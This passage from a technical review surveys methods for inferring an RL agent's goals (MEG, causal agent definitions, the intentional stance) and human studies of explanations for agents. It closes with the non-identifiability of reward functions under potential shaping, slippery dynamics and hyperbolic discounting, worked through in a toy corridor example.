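When the reward is unknown, MEG is the highest score of any reward in a chosen class. If the class includes rewards for the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one of those rewards is the trivial one for doing whatever the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the analyst choose which outcomes the rewards can depend on.

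Suppose a lamp in the corridor switches on or off at random before each move, and a system moves right when the lamp is on and left when it is off. Suppose also that the class contains only rewards that depend on which cell the system is in. The lamp does not affect where a move leads, so the planner for any such reward ignores it. The system moves right half the time in every cell, so no reward in the class predicts its moves better than random guessing, and MEG is 0. The rule about the lamp predicts every move, so the input-output account describes the behaviour better. The trivial reward does not obscure this difference because it is outside the class.

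A system's score may also be misleadingly low if its goal involves an outcome that the analyst overlooked. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as measuring the evidence that certain outcomes provide, and a low score does not rule out a goal. An agent can also score low because it lacks skill, even if it is using all the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow.

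MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's actions affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the agent must score at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. An agent that is goal-directed about next week is therefore also goal-directed about tomorrow, so an analyst does not have to watch indefinitely to find evidence of a goal. But it also means that a high score for collecting a coin does not show whether the agent wants the coin or something the coin leads to.

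### Experiments on a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff along the top row. At each step, there is a 30% chance that wind also moves it up one square. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They calculated MEG for this reward and for the best reward they could find with a small neural network that took only the agent's state as input.

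In one experiment, policies made random errors at a rate $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best reward found. At 0.5 the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 0.9 both were below 0.1. This decline is expected, since a policy that acts almost at random is not directed towards any goal.

The large gap at 0.1 is more surprising, because the policy takes the best action for the true reward most of the time. A likely reason is that the policy and the planner make different kinds of mistakes. The policy slips as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A maximum-entropy planner with the true reward seldom slips there, unless $\beta$ is so low that it also errs nearly everywhere else. A neural network can fit the policy's errors better by finding a reward with a smaller penalty for the cliff. If so, the best-fitting reward partly compensates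 for an incorrect planner, and it would be a mistake to read it as the agent's goal.

In another experiment, the policies were optimal, but the goal region covered between one and four squares.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy is aiming for it. This explains most of the fall in the middle column, although the score rises slightly at four squares. The last column stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its route better than the true reward does. The most predictive reward can therefore differ from the training reward even when the policy is perfectly trained. With one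 goal square, the best reward found scored below the true one, which is possible because the search may miss the best reward and so gives only a lower bound on the best score.

The experiments are small, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in larger environments. It also requires running different policies in the environment, so recordings are not enough. MEG measures prediction only in the situations that the agent normally reaches, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the starting state and then spend their time in different places. In the original CoinRun levels, a reward for the coin could score well even though it no longer predicts the agent's behaviour once the coin moves.

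### Changing the effects of an action

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They object that the method of Orseau and colleagues uses only a system's actual behaviour. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They also point out that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its input-output rule is already so short that no goal could describe its behaviour more briefly.

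The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right gives the mouse a 70% chance of the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gives it 30%.

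Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips to the opposite side 75% of the time, which makes left the better choice. If the mouse learns about the change over repeated trials and starts choosing left, it meets the definition of an agent. The experimenter can also test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake by giving it the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

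Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into algorithms that identify a system's decisions and goals from experiments. They prove that the algorithms are correct under several assumptions, including that the system knows about each experimental change and responds optimally. A trained network that pursues a goal imperfectly may not satisfy these assumptions.

The definition fits trained policies awkwardly. The thermostat connected to a cooler is not an agent by itself because it does not adapt, but the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most trained policies, which would respond to new effects only if someone retrained them.

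The coin-seeking corridor network shows how strict this test is. With normal controls, it follows the coin to any cell, and a reward for reaching the coin predicts its moves in every layout. If we swap the controls, the network presses the same buttons as before and moves in the wrong direction. It therefore fails the test, although the reward still usefully describes its behaviour under the conditions it can handle. A network with memory could pass if it detected that its actions had new effects and adjusted without retraining.

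MacDermott and Everitt worked on both this definition and MEG, and MacDermott and colleagues criticise the definition in the later MEG paper. The algorithms need someone to label some variables as *mechanisms*, such as the slipperiness of the ice, but the definition does not specify what makes a variable a mechanism. Without those labels, the algorithms find no agent in the mouse and cheese example, even though the causal structure is the same. The definition also gives only a yes or no, while MEG allows degrees. But they acknowledge that testing a system under changed conditions has an advantage over MEG, because it could separate real goals from ones that merely coincide with them in ordinary conditions. They suggest calculating MEG under such changes, but leave this for future work.

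The level of detail in the description also affects which agents the algorithms find. Kenton and colleagues apply their method to an actor and critic in a single-step task. The actor chooses whichever action the critic rates highest, and the critic adjusts its ratings to match the reward. The algorithms identify two agents with different goals. If we leave the critic out of the description, they identify a single agent that pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

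### Can behaviour reveal an agent?

All these tests assume that behaviour can distinguish goal-directed systems from others. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) challenge that assumption in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system by its complete policy, which specifies how it would respond to every sequence of inputs. An observer can then attribute to the system a goal, meaning an event that counts as success, and possibly false beliefs about its environment. The attribution is permissible if, under those beliefs, the policy gives the highest possible chance of succeeding at least once.

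On these terms, every system has at least one permissible attribution. Even a random policy is optimal in an environment where success does not depend on what the system does. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a policy can be uniquely optimal for some goal and set of beliefs if and only if it is deterministic, so a thermostat and a chess program both qualify.

The proof in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), uses a formal version of the trivial reward. For any deterministic policy, it constructs an environment that gives a 75% chance of success at each step as long as the system does what the policy would do. After the first departure, success becomes impossible. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, whereas one that departs from it at the second step has had only two chances to succeed, so it fails one time in sixteen.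 In effect, the observer credits the system with the belief that acting any differently would make success impossible.

McGregor and colleagues describe this as a kind of no-go theorem for approaches like the one in *Agents and Devices*, which McGregor co-wrote. They doubt that testing whether behaviour is optimal for some goal can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents.

The theorem rules out a test based on fit alone. But Orseau and colleagues had already accepted that any system can be described as an agent or a device, and they test which description is more probable given the observer's prior weights. An environment that specifies the right response to every input takes as long to describe as the policy, so a prior that favours short descriptions would give it little weight. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to rank attributions, and they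 suspect that the trivial attribution is rarely useful for explaining a real agent.

They think that the answer may involve limits on what a system can remember or compute. Suppose a driver with no memory wants to take the second of endlessly many identical exits. A driver who always continues or always exits will never succeed. One who continues with probability $p$ at each exit succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 0.5. The single best policy among drivers with no memory is therefore random, which could not be the case among all possible drivers. Once we take a system's limits into account, different behaviours count as signs of a goal.

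Another option is to test the system's internal states as well as its behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) assumes that we know these states and how they change. A system passes if we can assign a belief to each state so that every change of state updates the belief by Bayes' theorem, and every action is optimal given the belief and some goal. This constrains the interpretation more than behaviour alone does, but it only tests whether the interpretation is consistent. It also excludes systems that only approximate Bayesian updating, as a trained network probably would.

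*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. The results with different sets of rules and goals support this. However, an analyst can choose between a particular reward and a particular rule without an absolute measure of goal-directedness. The proof by McGregor and colleagues assumes that the observer already knows how the system would respond to every input, which leaves nothing to predict. An analyst who has only recordings from the original corridor still has to predict behaviour in other situations. A trivial reward based on those recordings gives no prediction for a coin in cell 1, but a reward for reaching the coin and the rule "always move right" give opposite predictions, so a single trial would count against at least one of them.

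## What people learn about an agent from each kind of explanation

A reward can score well on a formal measure and still be useless to the person reading it. The intentional-stance argument rests on the assumption that people already understand one another through goals, and so need little training to use a reward explanation. Several experiments provide evidence on whether this is true.

### Inverse planning

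*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that people infer goals by *inverse planning*. An observer has a rough idea of how a rational agent would pursue each possible goal, and uses Bayes' theorem to infer the goal from the agent's actions. This is the same calculation as in Bayesian IRL, used here as a theory of human thought. Suppose object A is behind a wall with a gap in it, and object B is beyond the end of the wall. An agent that walks past the gap is probably heading for B, because an agent that wanted A would have gone through. If the wall had no gap, the same walk would fit both goals.

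Baker and colleagues ran three experiments in which people watched animated agents move through simple mazes and judged their goals. They compared these judgements with several inverse-planning models, each with different prior assumptions about which goals were likely. The results supported the view that people's inferences are approximately rational. According to a later summary in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, models of this kind can closely match people's inferences about preferences, rewards, beliefs and habits.

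An inferred goal can also help people predict what an agent will do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used a similar model to predict an agent's actions in new situations or when its surroundings changed. *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* reports that people playing a predator-prey game could work out, just by watching a virtual predator, how much it valued different features of its environment, and that they used this knowledge to plan their own moves.

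People can therefore apply inverse planning to artificial agents. But the predator had preferences that people could infer, and the mazes had rules that were easy to picture. A trained network may have no such preferences, or may act in a world whose rules the observer doesn't know.

### Predicting from goals or from similar cases

An observer could also ignore goals and expect an agent to do what it did before in similar situations. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied which approach people take. A *policy summary* is a small set of examples of an agent's actions, chosen to help a reader predict the rest. The best examples depend on how the reader generalises from them, so Lage and colleagues wrote a separate algorithm to choose examples for each approach.

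The first algorithm is designed for a reader who infers a reward by maximum entropy IRL and then plans with it. Each example shows that the agent's action was at least as good as the alternatives, which rules out some rewards, and the algorithm picks examples that together rule out as many as possible. The second is designed for a reader who imitates the agent, and picks examples that minimise the reader's expected errors in the remaining states. In simulations, a summary made for one kind of reader usually worked badly for the other. On the test questions later given to people, simulated readers got 67% to 100% right with a matching summary and 11% to 33% with the wrong one.

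Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people online. Each person saw one summary of one agent and predicted nine more of its actions. One agent treated simulated HIV patients by switching two drugs on or off in response to six blood measurements, which people saw as bar charts, with the measurements' names disguised. The other moved around a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour carried a different reward. Nobody saw the rewards. Afterwards, people described how they had made their predictions, and the researchers classified the descriptions.

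| | HIV treatment | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Described predicting by similarity | 78% | 15% |
| Described predicting by goals | 1 person | 27% |
| Accuracy with examples chosen for imitation | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy with examples chosen for IRL | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy expected from guessing | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the HIV task, nearly everyone whose description was clear had relied on similarity, and people did significantly better with the examples chosen for imitation. Lage and colleagues had expected goals to be harder to use here, because it is hard to see how the drugs change a patient's condition. Someone who was simply told the reward would have the same difficulty, since knowing that the agent is rewarded when a certain measurement falls does not help a reader who doesn't know which drug lowers it.

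In the gridworld, people who described a goal predicted 66% of the agent's actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described using similarity. One person in the goal group wrote that the computer seemed to be "always working towards a blue square". But the groups contained only 20 and 11 people, respectively. The overall averages imply that the remaining participants, whose descriptions were too vague to classify, also scored about 27%. People who described a goal therefore did better than everyone else, which is little evidence against using similarity in particular.

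Participants also chose their own strategies and described them only after making their predictions. More attentive participants may have been both more accurate and more likely to work out a goal. The result suggests that people with a good idea of the agent's goal tend to predict its behaviour well in a simple environment, but it does not show that telling the other participants the goal would have raised their scores to 66%.

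Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), propose choosing examples for a reader who infers rewards according to what the reader currently believes. They score each example by dividing the probability of the agent's action under its true reward by the action's average probability under the rewards the reader still considers possible. If the agent goes right with probability 0.9 and the reader expects this with probability 0.3, the example scores 3. If the reader already expects it with probability 0.9, the example scores only 1, because it would teach the reader nothing. They tested the method in simulation and left human studies to future work. The method assumes that readers do Bayesian IRL, but only one of the 72 people in the HIV task described reasoning about goals.

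### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people directly what an agent was trying to do. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. The 100 participants saw moments from the game, each with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each participant answered four questions for each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind.

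One explanation was a video of what the agent had done after a similar moment in its training. Another was a graph and written summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. A third described the agent's next action in words, and the fourth was a saliency map for that action. The table also shows how often people were right when they said they were confident or very confident.

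| What people saw | Correct answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar past behaviour | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

The videos, which show only the agent's behaviour, worked best. This fits the theory of inverse planning, since people watched where the agent went and inferred why. People still struggled to tell apart goals that lead to similar behaviour. For the agent that ate dots, only about 41% of answers were correct, compared with 25% from guessing, and people often mistook it for the agent that ate pills and ghosts.

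The reward forecasts gave the size and timing of future rewards without identifying the events that would produce them. They helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. People identified its goal 50.5% of the time but averaged about 30% on the other three. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider important for a given goal differ from those the networks use.

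People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance poorly. They rated the next-action descriptions almost as highly as the videos, although they were correct roughly half as often with the descriptions. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, despite doing better with them than with the descriptions or the saliency maps. This is a reason to be cautious about evidence from preferences alone, such as the clinicians' preference for decision boundaries over an inferred reward.

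Towers and colleagues acknowledge that four questions per explanation is not many, that they did not check people's attention during the main task, and that some participants found the explanations confusing. They also had no group that saw the game without an explanation, so we can compare the results only with guessing.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) did include such a group in *GANterfactual-RL*. They trained three Pac-Man agents, one focused on eating blue ghosts, one on eating power pills and one on avoiding ordinary ghosts. Every participant saw five important moments from each agent's play, along with the action it took. Two groups also saw *counterfactual* images, which alter the screen slightly to try to make the agent choose a different action. For example, if an agent takes a detour but would go straight to a pill once a ghost is removed from the picture, it is probably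 avoiding the ghost. Participants then picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and earned one point for each agent they got right.

People who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.8 points out of 3, compared with 1.18 for those who saw images made with an older method and 1.65 for those who saw images from the new method. An input-output explanation can therefore help people identify what an agent pursues. The size of the effect is less certain, because Huber and colleagues excluded 7 of the 30 people recruited for the new method and none from the group without counterfactuals. Some of the grounds for exclusion, such as never looking at the counterfactuals, could apply only to the groups that had them, so the people who remained in the new-method group may have been more attentive.

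Participants also chose which agent should play for them if they wanted more points or a longer game, and the counterfactuals made no significant difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but one that hunts blue ghosts can outscore it. Knowing an agent's goal may therefore not be enough to predict how well the agent will do.

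Huber and colleagues compare their results with two earlier studies that used similar tasks. In the first, also by Huber and others, people who saw saliency maps earned 37% of the available points, and adding the maps did not help more than showing the example states alone. In the second, by Septon and colleagues, people earned 60% with *reward decomposition*, which splits an agent's predicted return into separate sources. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the participants and agents were different.

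### Reward bars, saliency maps and prediction

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition and saliency maps in one experiment. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each turn. Its designers divided the reward into six types, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one, and the agent learned a separate action value for each type $c$:

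$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent chose the action with the highest total. The *reward bars* showed the six parts of each possible action's total, so people could see which gains and losses the agent expected.

The participants were 124 university students who had never taken a course in AI. Some saw reward bars, some saw saliency maps, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 turns, they predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation if it had one. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

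Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly better than the control group. When Anderson and colleagues combined the groups, people who saw reward bars did significantly better than people who did not (p = 0.012), while the advantage of seeing saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). But participants got credit for saying that the agent maximises its score, and the tutorial had described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this aim, 36 had seen the bars, so some of the benefit may come from people repeating what the tutorial said.

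Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent put too much weight on the risk of hurting its own side. During training, random exploration sometimes made the agent attack friendly units, and its estimates still included those penalties after the exploration had stopped. This error was in the agent's value estimates, so a description of its reward function would not have revealed it.

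Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied widely from turn to turn and showed no sign of improving as people saw more explanations. At one turn, everyone who had seen only the reward bars predicted wrongly. Anderson and colleagues think these participants needed the saliency maps to realise how much attention the agent paid to its own health. At three other turns, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Too much information may have contributed, since the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

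Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, also tested prediction by having forty people watch clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man and predict its next move. Half then saw screenshots from the clip, and half saw maps that shaded each object by how removing it would raise or lower the agent's estimate of its future reward. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the map group 58.0%, which is not a significant difference. But the groups were small, and the spread of scores is compatible with the maps doing anything from lowering accuracy by about six percentage points to raising it by about nine.

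The maps helped in some scenes. In one, 75% of the screenshot group predicted that Ms. Pac-Man would turn left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry on that side. She kept going down towards some dots, as 60% of the map group had predicted. The screenshot group had assumed a sensible goal that did not match the agent's behaviour, and the maps helped correct that assumption.

### Testing an inferred reward on people

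None of these experiments gave people a reward inferred from an agent's behaviour. Lage and colleagues showed only examples of actions, while the reward forecasts and reward bars came from the agents' own estimates of future reward. Such estimates can be misleading about an agent's goal, as those of the CoinRun critic were.

Towers and colleagues also treated the training reward as the correct answer. This is reasonable if the agent learned to pursue that reward, but it would not work for the CoinRun agent. A participant who recognised that the agent simply runs to the right would lose a point for not saying that it wants the coin.

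Some newer studies look for the best way to teach people a robot's reward function. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people learned which features affected the reward, watched demonstrations to work out how much each feature mattered, and then predicted the robot's behaviour in new environments. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) added tests and feedback during the lessons, and *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) compares three formats for those tests. All three use a reward that the researchers already know, rather than one that an analyst had to recover from a trained network, and none compares a reward with an input-output account.

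*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses inferred rewards. A robot arm had learned a reward that left the importance of one feature unclear, and it asked people for more demonstrations. Some people received an explanation that named the feature, some watched the robot act on its current reward, and others received no extra information. The study measured how much the new demonstrations improved the inferred reward, but not whether people could predict the robot's behaviour.

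A direct test would start with trained agents and the rewards that an IRL method had inferred from their behaviour. All participants would watch the same recordings, and researchers would then randomly assign them to receive the inferred reward in words, a decision tree that takes about as long to read, the training reward, or no explanation. Participants would predict each agent's actions in unseen states from familiar levels and in altered levels, such as ones with a moved coin or a new wall. Researchers would score the predictions against what the agent does, including its mistakes. Some agents should have learned something other than their training reward, since otherwise people could do well just by guessing what the designer wanted.

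Another group should receive a plausible but false reward, to test whether people rely on an explanation even when it conflicts with the recordings. The experiment should also include an environment that people find hard to plan in, like the HIV task, where some participants could use a program that calculates the best action for any reward they enter. If the inferred reward helped only the people with this program, the obstacle would be planning rather than understanding the goal.

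## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Many reward functions usually fit an agent's behaviour equally well, and often no amount of further observation would separate them. Because of this problem, called *non-identifiability*, researchers have to pick one reward function before they can show it to people. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, like a choice of units, but some of it is between reward functions that look like quite different goals. How much ambiguity remains depends on what the analyst assumes about the planner, the rule that turns the agent's reward into behaviour.

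### Zero rewards and rescaled rewards

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action earns more than another and so every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell acknowledged this when they formulated inverse reinforcement learning.

An analyst can exclude the zero reward by making an assumption about how the agent chooses between equally good actions. Skalse and colleagues assume that a perfect agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. If the corridor agent never moves left, then moving left must be worse than moving right, so the reward cannot be 0 everywhere. A trained network may violate this assumption by settling ties the same way each time. In the corridor without discounting, for instance, moving left does not reduce the total reward, but a network might still always move right. The analyst would then infer a preference that the agent's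 reward does not contain. Skalse and colleagues consider this a mild error for anyone who wants to use the inferred reward to choose actions, because it still ranks actions that were worse under the agent's reward as worse.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best actions unchanged. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, a reward of 1 for the coin with $\beta = 10$ and a reward of 2 with $\beta = 5$ produce the same action probabilities. If $\beta$ is unknown, behaviour cannot show whether the agent values the coin more or chooses more reliably.

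Adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every step doesn't change which policies are best if the task never ends, since every policy then gains the same total, $c/(1-\gamma)$. But in the corridor, reaching the coin ends the episode. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that wanders forever collects $10c$, while one that takes the coin from cell 2 gets $1 + c$. If $c$ is greater than 1/9, the best policy is therefore never to take the coin.

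### Potential shaping

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed that a reward can change much more drastically than this without changing which policies are optimal. Their method, *potential shaping*, gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. States that end the episode must have a potential of 0, but the other potentials can be anything. The new reward is

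$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the extra terms along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, discounting as usual:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The positive part of each bracket cancels the negative part of the next. What is left at the far end shrinks to nothing through discounting, or is 0 because the episode has ended. The return from a state therefore falls by that state's potential, whatever the agent does next, so

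$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount of value, so the best action stays the best. A Boltzmann-rational agent's action probabilities also stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between action values. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds for a maximum-entropy planner.

In the corridor, suppose the potentials of cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 5 and 0, and the discount is 0.9.

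| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original action value | Shaped action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Right in cell 1, into cell 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Left in cell 2, back to cell 1 | 0 | −5 | 0.81 | −4.19 |
| Right in cell 2, to the coin | 1 | −4 | 1.00 | −4.00 |

Moving right is still optimal in both cells, although someone who read only the shaped rewards would probably say that the agent likes the middle of the corridor and dislikes the coin. In cell 2, both moves bring a loss, but taking the coin brings the smaller one. The agent gains nothing by moving in and out of the middle, because the 4.5 it earns on the way in exactly offsets the discounted penalty for stepping back, 0.9 × 5.

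Single entries in a reward function can therefore be misleading. The difference in return between two paths from the same state is safer to interpret, because shaping lowers both returns by the same amount.

### What each kind of behaviour leaves open

The corridor has four possible transitions, so a reward function for it consists of four numbers. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$, and moves right in some cell with probability $p$, the gap between its two action values there is

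$$Q^*(s,\text{right}) - Q^*(s,\text{left}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 10$, the agent moves right with probability 0.71 in cell 1 and 0.87 in cell 2, which gives gaps of about 0.09 and 0.19. These gaps give two equations for four unknowns. The two remaining degrees of freedom are the potentials of cells 1 and 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. In an environment without randomness, the complete policy of either a Boltzmann-rational or a maximum-entropy agent determines the rewards of all possible transitions up to potential shaping. Both kinds of agent therefore leave the same kind of ambiguity, but an analyst may infer different rewards depending on which kind they assume, as with the driver who used three routes equally often.

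A perfectly optimal agent reveals less, because its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. Any reward $R'$ fits such an agent if we can assign each state a value $\Psi(s)$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality for the agent's optimal actions and for no others. In the corridor, we could set $\Psi$ to 0 in every cell. Moving right must then pay 0, while moving left can pay any negative number, whether −0.01 or −1,000. An agent with a faint dislike of going left and one that would give up almost anything to avoid it behave identically as long as neither makes a mistake. A noisy agent's mistakes are what allow the analyst to measure the difference.

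These results assume that the analyst knows what the agent would do in every state, but recorded runs may not cover every state. A perfect agent that starts in cell 2 never enters cell 1, so its runs hardly limit the rewards for moves made there. Each of those moves could have a reward of 100, provided that the penalty for stepping back from cell 2 is large enough to outweigh them. An analyst who has the network can place the agent in cell 1 and see what it does.

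Randomness in the environment adds more ambiguity. Suppose the floor of cell 2 is slippery, so moving right reaches the coin with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. All three planners use only the average immediate reward of an action, so the analyst cannot distinguish rewards with the same average.

| Reward for reaching the coin | Reward for slipping | Average |
|---|---|---|
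| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 8 | −28 | 0.8 |

We might say that one of these agents wants the coin, one enjoys slipping and one dreads it, but all three behave identically. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change to the reward function *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between the possible next states.

### When the environment changes

The three reward functions would no longer all produce the same behaviour if the floor were more slippery. If the agent slipped half the time, the average reward for moving right in cell 2 would be 0.5 under the function that rewards reaching the coin, 2 under the one that rewards slipping and −10 under the one that penalises slipping. An agent with the last function would stop trying to reach the coin.

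Skalse and colleagues show that reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one environment can differ almost arbitrarily in another. An analyst can choose any average reward for each action whose effects differ between the two environments, and some reward function will fit the old behaviour perfectly and produce exactly those averages in the new environment. Without further assumptions, an inferred reward therefore guarantees nothing about how the agent would respond to the change, even if the analyst knows its old policy completely.

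This theorem relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. Restricting the analysis to *state-action* rewards, which depend only on the current state and the action taken, rules out redistribution but makes potential shaping more dangerous.

Shaping written over transitions doesn't change which behaviour is optimal under any dynamics, because the terms cancel along every path, regardless of how likely the path is. In the original corridor, moving right from cell 1 always led to cell 2, so an analyst could also record the same 4.5 as a bonus for pressing the right-hand button in cell 1. The two forms are equivalent as long as the corridor stays the same.

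Suppose a wall now separates cells 1 and 2, and a passage leads from the left of cell 1 straight to the coin, which still gives a reward of 1. Under the transition version, an agent that pushes against the wall stays in cell 1 and gets a bonus of 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so it does better to take the passage. Under the button version, every push earns a bonus of 4.5, for a discounted total of 45 if the agent pushes forever, so the predicted agent ignores the coin and keeps pushing. Before the change, a deduction of 5 for leaving cell 2 offset this bonus, but the agent no longer reaches cell 2.

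A state-action reward can therefore depend on the dynamics under which the analyst inferred it. This matters in adversarial IRL, where the reward term $g(s,a)$ may include some of the shaping that $h$ was meant to capture. Writing rewards over transitions does not solve the problem by itself. The old corridor had no direct step from cell 1 to cell 3, so the agent's behaviour there did not constrain the reward for taking the new passage. The transition-based reward gave the right prediction only because we extended the same formula to that step.

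Skalse and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that observing the agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. On the slippery floor, observing the agent at a second slip rate would give a second equation for the two unknown rewards, provided the agent can detect the change and respond to it.

### Other ways of discounting the future

Potential shaping also depends on the discount factor. With a discount of 0.9, stepping into the middle of the corridor and back earned nothing under the shaped reward. With a discount of 0.5, the same trip earns 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2, and the best policy is to shuttle between cells 1 and 2 forever. Under the original reward, the best policy is still to go to the coin. Two rewards that no observer could tell apart at a discount of 0.9 therefore lead to different behaviour at 0.5.

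Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study this problem for agents that do not discount by a constant factor at each step. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, a reward received after $t$ steps has weight $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ is a positive constant, so preferences can reverse as time passes. Behavioural research suggests that this form of discounting describes people better than a constant factor.

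In their example, an agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), exercise at the next step (−16), and enjoy the benefits at the step after (30). It can also go home for a reward of 0, either at the start or after buying the membership. With $k = 1$, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. But once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. What the agent does depends on how it deals with this change in preference.

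| Agent | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Sticks to the preferences it had at the start | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Naïve | Makes a new plan at each step and assumes it will follow it | Buys the membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its own later choices | Goes home at once |

The same reward and the same discounting thus lead to three different behaviours. Inferring the reward from the behaviour can also go wrong. An analyst who assumed a perfect planner with a constant discount factor, and who knew that going home had a reward of 0, could explain the naïve agent's behaviour only by supposing that buying a membership does not have a negative reward.

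Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of noisy naïve and sophisticated agents determines the reward up to modified forms of potential shaping. They then consider an analyst who wants to know which policies would be optimal for the agent under a constant discount factor. In nearly every environment where all episodes end, whatever the true reward is, another reward fits the observed behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies under the constant factor. The exception is when the agent's own discounting and the constant factor give the same relative weight to the first step of delay.

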